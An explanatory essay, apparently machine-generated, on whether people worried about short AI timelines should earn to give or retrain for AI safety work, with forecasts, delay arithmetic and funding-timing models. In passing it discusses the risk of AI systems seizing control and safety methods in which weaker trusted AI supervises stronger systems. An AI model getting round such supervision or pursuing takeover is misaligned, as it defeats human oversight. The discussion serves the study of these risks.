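# Earning to Give and Fast Retraining for AI Safety When Time Is Short

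## The two routes and what a short timeline means

Earning to give and fast retraining are two ways for a person outside AI safety to contribute to it. AI safety work is research, policy, advocacy and supporting work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. A person who earns to give takes or keeps a better-paid job and donates a large part of the income to pay for other people to do that work. A person who retrains spends between a few weeks and about a year learning the skills for it, then looks for a job in the field.

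The choice is most urgent for someone who thinks very capable AI may arrive within a few years, whether that person is a software engineer with a good salary, a mid-career lawyer or a student about to graduate. A plan that won't produce results until 2040 has little appeal for any of them. They have to consider both the size of their contribution and the lag, which is the time between deciding to give or retrain and the first useful safety work that results.

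### The work and the employers

Technical researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and look for ways to keep control of systems that do not. Evaluators measure what the systems can do. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), for example, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete on its own. Policy specialists draft rules and advise governments, while advocates try to win public and political support. Operations staff, such as managers, accountants and recruiters, support all these people. Grantmakers find and evaluate projects and decide which ones receive philanthropic money.

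Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI systems, have their own safety teams. Non-profits, universities, governments and think tanks such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain also hire, and foundations such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) employ grantmakers.

In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he co-founded, Benjamin Todd says that AI safety is broader than the small group of machine-learning researchers outsiders often picture. When the charity asked organisations that it considers impactful about their worst talent shortages, many named operations. Todd adds communications, policy and government work. An accountant who wants to help may therefore have less to learn than she fears. However, a shortage does not guarantee her a job, and Todd warns that many of these posts attract a lot of applicants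 per place.

### Four terms, and a choir

Suppose a choir has twenty sopranos and one bass, and a man who can sing bass is deciding whether to join. His marginal impact is the difference one more singer makes, given the singers already there. A second bass adds a good deal, while a twenty-first soprano would add almost nothing. The counterfactual is what would have happened without him. The choir might have carried on with its one bass, or a neighbour might have taken the place. Replaceability is how close the neighbour would have come to singing as well as he does. The opportunity cost is the value of the best thing he gives up by going to rehearsals, such as a paid evening shift. If he instead worked the shift and gave his wages to the choir so that it could hire a bass, he would be earning to give.

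Replaceability reduces the impact of both routes. A newly hired researcher adds only the difference between her work and what the runner-up would have done. A donor adds little if a foundation would have paid for the same project a month later.

### Earning to give since 2011

*Earning to give*, the current guide from the charity 80,000 Hours, cites John Wesley and Friedrich Engels as forerunners. Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers in the eighteenth century to gain, save and give all they could, and Engels worked in textile management to support Karl Marx. The modern version is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011, and the charity strongly emphasized earning to give in its early years, according to the EA Forum's entry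 *80,000 Hours*.

The case for earning to give rested on replaceability. The test in the EA Forum's entry *Earning to give* is whether someone in a lucrative career could pay for at least one charity worker as competent as himself. The argument is that he often could, because salaries vary widely between careers and money can go to any cause. The charity worker, meanwhile, usually does only slightly more good than the person who would otherwise have had the job. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google, became the standard example. In the guide's illustration, he earns $250,000 and gives away half, which is enough to pay nearly two non-profit heads at $65,000 each. This works only if capable people are available to hire, and 80,000 Hours concedes that there may have been none in the areas Kaufman cared about.

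That concession was already central in July 2015, when MacAskill wrote on the 80,000 Hours site that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. He had asked four members of the team, including himself, what share of altruistic graduates of a good university, open to any career, should plan to do so. Their answers ranged from 10 to 20 per cent. Effective altruist organisations were reporting that they lacked people more than money, and some donors could each already pay the salaries of several workers. Good Ventures, a foundation, planned to spend billions over the following decades, and AI safety research had wealthy backers in Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. MacAskill also argued that because many people would consider only earning to give, those open to other careers should choose something scarcer. He regretted that early publicity had led the public to see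 the charity as a promoter of earning to give.

The poll, which MacAskill called a straw poll, was about graduates with forty working years ahead, not an engineer who expects five. He also acknowledged that the shortage of people might be temporary, because fields as small as AI safety could start new activities and absorb much more money.

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of earning to give, and 80,000 Hours held him up as an example. FTX collapsed in 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud the following year. Yet ordinary earning to give fared better in the years after the collapse than in the years before. In *AMA earning to give*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argues that the movement had moved too far from donating before FTX fell and welcomes its return as one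 of several respectable options.

80,000 Hours now reserves the term "earning to give" for people who take a higher-earning job they believe is morally neutral or better and give a large part of the extra earnings (typically 20 to 50 per cent of the whole salary) to highly effective organisations. For people concerned about AI safety, the first condition may rule out some of the best-paid jobs open to a software engineer, which are at companies that build frontier AI. The charity does not think earning to give is typically the best way to make an impact, and recommends it mainly to people who fit a high-earning job well, who already have one and do not want to leave, or who have found no suitable direct work. Kaufman left Google in 2022 for direct work on early detection of pandemics.

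Parts of that guide are out of date. For example, it still describes Bankman-Fried as facing charges. Todd's remarks from May 2026 reflect his more recent thinking. He rejects the common belief that money can do little in AI safety, citing METR, whose staff told him they had about thirty promising projects but the capacity for only one or two in the next quarter. He also says that people who can change careers will have a bigger impact by doing so than by donating. He said this six months before Anthropic went public in November 2026, which changed the amount of money available.

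### Retraining since 2015

The other route, retraining, is newer because for a long time AI safety was barely a field. In 2015, MacAskill described it as having been extremely niche only two years before, and its few researchers had largely taught themselves. Todd recalls that in 2015 or 2016, after OpenAI was founded and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, 80,000 Hours issued what he calls a "mini call to action" to work on AI. He says many of those who followed it now hold senior positions in non-profits, safety teams or governments, but he does not say how many tried and failed.

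Jess Whittlestone's career shows how people used to make such a move. She studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, moved into AI ethics and policy, and eventually led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, finding each step by exploring.

Todd describes a standard sequence for newcomers in 2026: a reading list, a course from the training organisation BlueDot, conversations with people at possible employers, applications to as many jobs and fellowships as possible and, if time remains, a project to show employers. A fellowship is a funded placement in which newcomers do research under a mentor, usually for about three months, though Todd mentions some that last one or two years. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and in 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people into AI safety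 work, with more headhunting and a job board more focused on it. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd, recommends a guide by one of the charity's advisers that mentions three months in its title, but this claim about speed needs separate evidence.

### Short timelines, AGI and the deadline

Someone with a short timeline thinks AI will probably be able to do most research and office work within about five years. This is different from predicting the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people define in different ways. One definition used on the forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics, which lags behind, so AI might do most remote jobs before it meets the definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the same definition omits the ability to pursue a long task independently, so AI might also meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

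The deadline that matters when choosing between the two routes is the uncertain date after which a person's further work or gifts can no longer change the outcome much. It may come before AGI, however AGI is defined. Todd estimates that once AI can do AI research, each leading company could run the equivalent of perhaps ten million researchers, and a newcomer's first paper would then count for little. A campaign for a law has to happen before the law is passed. The deadline may also come later, if governments or companies slow development down, or if the first very capable systems leave much for people to decide. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd urges people to ask when their own impact will peak and to worry less about the exact date of AGI.

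### How far the forecasts diverge

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its estimates every few months. Its April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives dates for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought this as likely as not, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the reason was METR's measurements, which showed that the length of software task AI can complete had been growing faster than the two men had assumed. They cut their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder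 must reliably complete, from three years of a person's work to one. That was a judgement, and another forecaster could reasonably have kept the three-year requirement.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and added two more methods, because nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder. The change was larger on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which was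 then less than fourteen months away.

A METR report influenced them most. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, while METR's own range was 1.3 to 3. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that high by November. A surprise that large is a good reason to change one's mind, but also to be cautious about the model that failed to predict it. The group published in a hurry, admits that there may be errors, and has not settled why its model was wrong. The simple extrapolations offered in support give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but some of them rely on Anthropic's own figures or on self-reported productivity gains, so their agreement is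 weaker evidence than it looks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives a date more than twenty years later. The institute asks a standing panel, which includes economists and policy specialists, how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance and the year 2050, a date that assumes AGI comes this century. The definition of AGI is also demanding, since AI must outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

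The definition, though demanding, explains little of the gap. AI that can automate all white-collar work would come close to meeting it, and Lifland and colleagues think such AI may well exist before 2028. Some of the remaining difference comes from timing, since the panel answered in April and May, and some from the wait until half the members agree. Most of it is disagreement about how fast AI will improve. A person has time for a doctorate if the panel's median is right, but perhaps only for one fellowship, or a year or so of donations, if the November forecast is right.

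### Todd's three scenarios

Todd turns this spread into three cases for career planning. In the first, the people at the leading companies are right: they automate AI research within a couple of years, and general-purpose AI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, they are right about the direction but too optimistic about the pace, and bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop producing gains, computing power becomes too expensive to keep expanding, and progress plateaus, possibly for several decades.

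Some people argue that everyone should act as though the first case were true, because the world would then be least prepared and leverage highest. Leverage means how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if a given timeline is correct. Todd partly agrees, but objects that people differ in what they can do by 2029. Someone with ten years in government might be able to help ten or a hundred times as much as a new graduate. The graduate would do better to build skills for the second case and accept the risk of being too late, while an established professional has less to gain by waiting and can concentrate on the first. Todd suggests that most people aim for a date somewhat later than the shortest forecast, to balance their growing ability against the field's declining leverage. He gave that advice in May. The AI Futures forecasts published in November fall at the early edge of his first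 case, so anyone who accepts them has less time to build ability than he assumed.

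## How delay and an uncertain deadline change the value of effort

Both routes take time to turn into safety work. An engineer who decides today to donate must first earn the money, unless she has savings, and then give it to a fund. A grantmaker there evaluates projects and makes a grant. The organisation that receives it advertises a post, hires someone and waits for the new employee to produce something useful. If the engineer retrains instead, she learns the basics, applies to a fellowship or similar programme, completes it, looks for a job and then needs some months in the job before she is productive. Each rejection may mean waiting for the next round of applications.

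The lag varies considerably within each route. A gift that saves a researcher from dismissal preserves work as soon as the money arrives. A gift that creates a new post takes longer to have an effect, and longer still if the only suitable candidates are newcomers who need training. Someone who retrains can shorten the lag by studying in the evenings while still employed. The examples here use lags of six months for giving and eighteen months for retraining, round numbers chosen to show the arithmetic.

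### A deadline with the same risk every month

A simple way to model an uncertain deadline is to assume that, until it arrives, its chance of arriving in the next month stays the same. If the median time to the deadline is M years, the chance that it is still ahead after t years is 2^(−t/M), which is a half after M years and a quarter after 2M years. With a median of three years, the risk is about 1.9 per cent a month, or 21 per cent a year.

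Suppose a person's work is worth v a year until the deadline and nothing afterwards. If she starts at once, its expected value is v times the average wait for the deadline, which is M / ln 2 (ln 2 is about 0.69). For a median of three years the average is 4.3 years, longer than the median because the deadline sometimes comes very late. If she starts after a lag of L years, there is a 2^(−L/M) chance that she is still in time. Because the monthly risk never changes, she can then expect the same average wait as before. So the expected value of a route with lag L is:

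v × (M / ln 2) × 2^(−L/M)

Integrating v × 2^(−t/M) from L to infinity gives the same result. The last factor is the share of the value that remains after the delay. The table compares it with the share that remains if the deadline is certain to fall exactly three years from now.

| Lag | Median 1 year | Median 3 years | Median 10 years | Fixed deadline at year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
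| 18 months | 35% | 71% | 90% | 50% |
| 4 years (a doctorate) | 6% | 40% | 76% | 0% |

An engineer might need eighteen months to retrain but only six to make her donations useful. If the median time to the deadline is three years, she should retrain if a year of her own work is worth at least 26 per cent more than the work her donations would buy in a year. The threshold falls to 7 per cent more with a ten-year median and rises to 100 per cent more with a one-year median. Salaries, skill and replaceability differ between people by far more than 26 per cent, so an extra year of lag should seldom decide the matter alone unless the median is very short.

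The shape of the forecast matters most for the doctorate. If the deadline is fixed at year three, the doctorate is worthless because it ends a year too late. If the deadline is uncertain with a median of three years, the doctorate keeps 40 per cent of its value, all of it from the chance that the deadline comes after year four. Assuming constant risk favours the doctorate, since it implies that if the deadline has not come by year four, the graduate can expect as much time before it as she had at the start.

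Real forecasts match neither of these patterns. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (Forethought, March 2026), reproduces a forecast by Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028 and the median 2030, but Kokotajlo gave a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than about 25 years. A constant monthly risk with a four-year median gives only about 1 per cent. A long tail like this makes slow plans look better than they do in the table, although Kokotajlo's timelines have shortened since then. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance that the AI comes first, so he estimates that the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. The formula, with a twelve-year median, gives 75 per cent.

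Treating all years alike also gives more weight to longer timelines. Suppose a student thinks the right median is equally likely to be two years or twenty. Under the formula, a doctorate keeps 81 per cent of her expected value, because nearly all her expected working years fall in the slow case. But if she thinks her career as a whole would matter about as much in either case, she should average the two shares, 25 and 87 per cent, which gives 56 per cent. The choice between these methods depends on how much leverage she thinks she would have in each case.

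### Whether to give early deadlines extra weight

In 2020, in a forum question titled *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, Kokotajlo suggested that AI safety might be more neglected if timelines are short, and that he should perhaps lean towards acting as if they were. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Less work will have gone into AI safety by an early deadline than by a late one.
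2. Each further unit of work adds less than the one before.
3. The risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, is higher if the deadline is early, so there is more risk to remove.
4. Preventing a takeover is worth about as much whenever the deadline comes.

If all four are true, effort makes more difference when the deadline is early, and people should favour plans that produce results soon more strongly than the probabilities alone would justify.

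Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount to that chance. The value of one more researcher-year is then inversely proportional to the total effort people will have made by the deadline. If that total is 5,000 researcher-years for an early deadline and 50,000 for a late one, an extra researcher-year does ten times as much good in the early case.

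He then compared work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years of 2015 with work aimed at the following fifty years, using estimates from a handful of researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the late scenario would receive ten times as much total effort. Multiplying these figures made work on the early scenario about 3.3 times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that scenario much less likely.

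However, this assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that an extra 1 per cent of effort today leads to an extra 1 per cent at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1 per cent is equally useful whenever the deadline comes, so the argument from future neglect disappears. The early scenario's only remaining advantage is that less total work had gone into it, by a factor of three in the median estimate, so adding 1 per cent took less work. Work on the early scenario is then about two-thirds as valuable as work on the late one (0.22 × 3 = 0.66). He thinks the right assumption is somewhere between the two. The estimates varied widely (from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total effort), so neither figure is very informative today, but the contrast is still useful. Neglect is a good reason to hurry for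 someone who reduces risk directly, but a much weaker one for someone who mainly recruits or trains others.

People also give more practical reasons. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that we can more accurately predict how AGI will be developed if it comes soon. A reply to Kokotajlo's question points out that, on short timelines, we know roughly which companies will build AGI, and that people who care about safety already work there. On longer timelines, a less sympathetic company or a national government might be in charge.

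In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor reply to the argument. They agree that the risk of takeover is probably higher on short timelines, because progress would probably be faster once AI could do AI research. The most promising safety methods also rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones, which is harder if the stronger ones improve suddenly. Their one reason for doubt is that current systems learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to train to share human values, and an early deadline makes it more likely that the first superhuman systems will be like them.

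Taylor and MacAskill object mainly to the fourth premise. Preventing a takeover is worth only as much as the future that follows, and that may depend on when AI research is fully automated. They compared three dates for this, the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. For each, they estimated the chances that humanity would avoid an extreme concentration of power, avoid other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, leave people with good enough values in charge, and then avoid serious mistakes in working out and combining those values. On a scale where the best achievable future is 1, Taylor's estimates multiply to 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, which makes the future worth 29 per cent more on the later timeline. MacAskill's multiply to 0.044 and 0.068, an increase of 54 per cent. Both rate 2045 well below 2035, mainly because they expect China to have more influence by then.

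If both dates are equally likely, a person who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if she could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. These numbers are uncertain. MacAskill and Taylor name the concentration of power as the main reason the 2027 future is worse, yet most of the gap in their table comes from the two estimates about values, which Taylor calls "illegible guesses". They also say they might easily have rated the short timeline highest on a different day. Their more lasting contribution is to show that the fourth premise needs its own argument.

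Even if their figures are right, neglect alone could outweigh them. According to a footnote in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum copy of the note, the number of people in effective altruism grew by 10 to 20 per cent a year between 2015 and 2020, and the money committed, excluding FTX, grew by about 24 per cent a year between 2015 and 2021. If the total effort on AI safety grows by 10 to 25 per cent a year, it will be two to six times as large after eight years. On Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, an extra unit of work in 2027 would then reduce risk two to six times as much as one eight years later. But a person's own resources can also grow in those eight years. Money earns a return, researchers learn and train others, and new organisations become able to spend more.

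For this reason, MacAskill and Taylor give different people different advice. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can do direct work now should probably focus on short timelines. They advise funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because on short timelines skilled people will be scarcer than money, and new projects need time to grow before they can make good use of tens of billions of dollars. Later, funders might also be able to pay for AI workers, whose numbers can grow much faster than human staff. They advise people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover to plan for even longer timelines.

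A newcomer fits none of these descriptions very well. If she starts retraining at the end of 2026 and needs eighteen months, she will miss the 2027 date, so the case for betting on it applies to her only if she can be useful almost at once, perhaps as an accountant or a recruiter. Someone with $30,000 to give also doesn't share a foundation's difficulty in spending billions, because she only has to find one organisation that can use the money this year.

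To add leverage to the model of lag, suppose that leverage halves for every H years later the deadline falls. The formula for the remaining share stays the same, except that a shorter period, M′, replaces the median, M, where 1/M′ = 1/M + 1/H. If both M and H are three years, M′ is a year and a half. A lag of eighteen months then leaves 50 per cent of the value instead of 71, and a doctorate leaves 16 per cent instead of 40.

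### Which kinds of work gain from waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, Toby Ord asks when an hour of work does the most to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, whatever the cause. He starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then find that another part of the problem was more important, or that other researchers would have solved her part anyway.

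Ord then gives four reasons to work early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it helps to correct its course as soon as possible. Self-improvement, such as taking a degree, is more useful the longer a person has to apply it. Investing money and recruiting people both produce growth that compounds, and Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early might well produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has what he calls serial depth, meaning that one step must be finished before the next can begin, as with the floors of a skyscraper. He is least sure of this last reason, because the business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most.

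Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He suggested that the best career advice might change over the decades, from building the movement to gathering flexible resources such as money, then to specialist technical work. In a survey he cites, the experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and a subgroup of leading AI researchers gave 2050. Even at the time, one reader asked in the comments whether 25 to 35 years was really so long.

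For someone who now expects the deadline in about three years, the same considerations mostly favour direct work. Nearsightedness is a much smaller problem, since researchers can study the systems that concern them and know which companies are building them. A movement that grows by 20 per cent a year takes almost four years to double, so it would not double before the deadline. Research that needs several steps in a row has to begin immediately to finish in time. Correcting course is still valuable, because a fund that backs the wrong projects this year may not get another chance. Self-improvement is worthwhile if it is quick, which favours a three-month fellowship over a long degree.

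### How fast a fund should spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, ask the same question about money. They imagine one funder who controls all the money meant for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year he can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, and he invests the rest. In its simplest form, with research only, the model consists of three equations:

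C′(t) = r × C(t) − x(t)

R′(t) = x(t)^η

U = ∫ p(t) × 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (R(t) − R₀))) dt

The first equation describes capital, C, which grows at the rate of return r and falls by whatever the funder spends, x. In the second, spending adds to the stock of research, R, with diminishing returns because η is less than 1. The third gives the overall chance of success, U. For each date t, it multiplies the chance p(t) that AGI arrives then by the chance of success given the research done so far, and adds up the results. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so more research helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. R₀ is the midpoint of the curve and l sets its steepness. A computer searches for the spending plan that makes U as large as possible.

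The funder starts with $4 billion. His capital grows by 20 per cent a year at first, slowing to 8.5 per cent, which is about the historical return on large American shares. Doubling the money spent on research in a year produces 1.23 times as much new research. Influence is less durable, and half of it fades in under three years. Cook and Corlouer varied the median date of AGI and the difficulty of the problem, calling it easy, medium or hard according to whether the chance of success would be 25, 10 or 4 per cent if AGI arrived that year. These are roughly the best shares of capital to spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030:

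| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Funders were spending at most 3 per cent at the time. An earlier date for AGI raises the best spending rate in every row, most sharply when the problem is hard, probably because of the S-shaped curve. If success is unlikely and AGI is decades away, funders can save until they have enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but with only eight years they have to spend sooner. The timing of spending also matters more when AGI is close. Compared with spending a steady 4 per cent a year, the best plan raises the expected chance of success by a relative 39 per cent in the medium case with a median AGI date of 2030, but by less than 2 per cent in the hard case with a median of 2050.

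The highest spending rates come from treating the inputs as known. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of them, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best simple plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent after that. Those results rest on few simulations. The model has around forty adjustable numbers, and Cook says he sometimes spent no more than five minutes thinking about one. It leaves out research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, and assumes that spending cannot delay AGI. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* objected that the 2 per cent annual discount for other catastrophes seemed far too high. A lower discount would reduce the best rate of spending.

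A simpler model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives much lower spending rates. The best rate peaks at 3 per cent a year if the median date for AGI is 2050, and is 5 per cent for the first ten years if the median is a decade away. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years. These rates are low partly because the model assumes that money left over after a safe AGI arrives still has value. An earlier version without that assumption led to much faster spending and sometimes used up the whole budget. A donor who cares only about preventing a disaster should therefore give less weight to the low figures.

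In both models, earlier AGI means faster spending, but neither covers a median AGI date only three years away. Their percentages are meant for someone who controls the whole budget. A small donor cannot noticeably change the overall rate, so she has no reason to copy it by giving away 10 per cent of her savings each year. All of her money does more good now if funders as a group are spending too slowly, but she does better to wait if they are already spending faster than good projects appear.

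### Investing first and giving later

Suppose a donor can give $10,000 today or invest it and give more in a few years. If a dollar buys the same amount of useful work at any time before the deadline, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the investment grows by enough to offset the lower chance of giving in time. If the median time to the deadline is M years, she needs an annual return of 2^(1/M) − 1, which is 26 per cent for a median of three years, 15 per cent for five and 7 per cent for ten. At the 8.5 per cent that Cook and Corlouer use as a long-run return, giving now is better if the median is less than about eight and a half years.

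A few donors might expect returns far above 8.5 per cent because they own shares in AI companies. MacAskill and Taylor agree that investing in the current leaders is most valuable on short timelines. But they expect that on a 2027 timeline the AI safety community would be unable to spend most of its wealth effectively before AI research was automated. The shares may therefore be worth most when donors have the least time to use the money. High past returns can also mislead. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer put the wealth behind effective altruism at $32.3 billion, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks.

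A donor might also want to keep a reserve for the moment when it becomes clear that AGI is about to arrive, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. They tested one that lets the funder spend 10 per cent of his money in the last six months, and found that it improves his prospects by 36 per cent. Yet the best plan with such an alarm involves spending more beforehand, not less. They expect last-minute money to do little for research, partly because only a few people inside the leading company may have the access to do anything useful.

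A short wait to choose better is easier to justify. With a three-year median, waiting three months reduces a gift's value by about 6 per cent, and a donor may well gain more than that by using the time to compare organisations. She should still set herself a deadline, because people who put off doing good may lose interest, as one reader of Ord's 2014 essay pointed out.

### Studying longer first

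The same arithmetic can be used to work out how much a long course has to improve a person's work to make up for the delay. With a three-year median, a four-year doctorate has to make each later year of work at least 2.5 times as valuable as it would be if the person started at once. With a ten-year median, an improvement of about a third is enough. If the median is three years and leverage also halves every three years, the doctorate has to make each later year more than six times as valuable.

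Multiplier's newsletter post *Timelines to what* works through an example with a shorter course. Someone is deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028, which would then make her 40 per cent more effective until the end of 2036. If she treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, seven years of ordinary work without the degree are worth exactly as much as five years at 1.4 times the value with it.

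The author then replaces the deadline with a judgement by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about when the decisions that matter most for AI will be made. Greenblatt puts 15 per cent of their importance before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029 to 2032, 20 per cent in 2033 to 2036 and 40 per cent later. Someone who starts work at once covers 60 points of importance by 2036. Someone who takes the degree first covers only the last 45, but multiplying these by 1.4 gives 63, so the degree is slightly better. Next, the author gives decisions before 2029 three times the leverage of those in 2029 to 2036, arguing that the problem is more neglected now and easier to target. Starting at once is then clearly better, with 90 points against 63 for the degree.

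The threefold weight comes from an internal survey about a slightly different question, and the author says it may be totally wrong. But any weight above 1.2 for the period before 2029 would still make the degree the worse choice. The result depends more on how much the degree would help her. Even with the threefold weight, the degree would be the better choice if it more than doubled her effectiveness, which is possible if she needs it to get a policy job at all.

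In *Broad Timelines*, Ord is more favourable to slow plans, and lists doctorates and major career changes among the things that can pay off very well after some years. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be her best about half the time after she accounts for AI timelines, because people's best options are often several times better than their second best. Ord's median is 2038, so his guess would be too optimistic for someone who expects the deadline in 2029.

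The value lost to studying also depends on what the student produces before she graduates. The doctorate in the table yields nothing useful for four years, but a student who chooses a safety topic may publish helpful research well before then. If her first useful paper appears after eighteen months and she keeps up the same pace, then with a three-year median her work keeps 71 per cent of its value instead of 40 per cent.

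## What one more donated dollar does in 2026

The effect of a donation depends on what other funders have already paid for and on what they do once they learn of it. The arithmetic of delay leaves out both factors and treats every dollar given before the deadline as buying the same amount of useful work. These factors have become harder to judge since Anthropic went public, because nobody knows how much of the new wealth will reach AI safety, or when.

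### Diminishing returns

A funder with a limited budget tries to pay for the best projects first, so each further dollar tends to do less good. Economists call this diminishing returns. Suppose twenty groups each need $1 million, and a fund with $5 million supports the five it thinks best. If someone gives the fund another million, that million goes to the sixth group and is worth whatever that group can do with it. If the first five do excellent research, a donor learns that the fund's average dollar was well spent, but very little about what the next dollar will do.

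Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule gives a rough estimate of how the value of a further dollar falls as the field's funding grows. Doubling the funding halves that value, and multiplying the funding by 3.5 reduces it to about 29 per cent of its earlier level.

Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants grew by about that factor, from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Yet Julian Hazell, who has worked there as a grantmaker, says the impact per dollar stayed about the same. The logarithmic rule assumes that funders already know all the projects worth paying for, but Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in size over the same period and found good projects it had previously lacked the staff to look for.

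This is a funder's assessment of its own grants, most of which had had little time to produce results. The increase also started from a low base. Coefficient Giving said in its review of 2024 that it had spent too slowly on technical safety, so part of the increase was catching up, and a second increase of the same size might go to weaker projects. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the field had run out of uses for money by 2025.

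### Displacement and a gift of $20,000

Displacement happens when a large funder gives less to a project because a small donor gave. Suppose Group A, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has a budget of $500,000. It has raised $300,000, and its main funder intends to cover the rest. A donor then gives $20,000, so the funder reduces its grant from $200,000 to $180,000. Group A does exactly what it would have done without the donation, and the funder has $20,000 more for something else.

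Group B does similar work, but the same funder has turned it down and nobody else has offered to help. It is about to lose a part-time researcher who costs $60,000 a year. A $20,000 gift would keep her for four more months, and all of it would pay for work that would otherwise not get done.

A simple formula covers both groups:

value of a donated dollar = (1 − d) × a + d × b

Here, a is what a dollar achieves at the group, b is what it achieves if it stays with the large funder, and d is the share of the gift that the funder offsets by giving less. Only b matters for Group A, where d is 1, and only a matters for Group B, where d is 0.

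Suppose a dollar spent at Group A this year is worth 1, a dollar at Group B is worth 0.7, and a dollar spent on the funder's next-best project is worth 0.8. The funder might immediately spend the money it has saved, or it might be unable to spend it for three years. In the second case, suppose the money earns 8.5 per cent a year and the median time to the deadline is three years. The money then grows by 28 per cent, but there is only a one-in-two chance that it can be spent before the deadline.

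| Where the $20,000 goes | What the large funder does | Value, in dollars spent at Group A this year |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Spends the money it saved this year | $16,000 |
| Group A | Spends it three years later | $10,200 |
| Group B | Nothing changes | $14,000 |

A displaced gift can therefore still do good, because it is in effect a gift to the large funder. If the donor trusts the funder's judgement and it spends promptly, this may do more good than giving to a weaker group herself. Group B is the better choice in this example only because the funder may be slow to spend.

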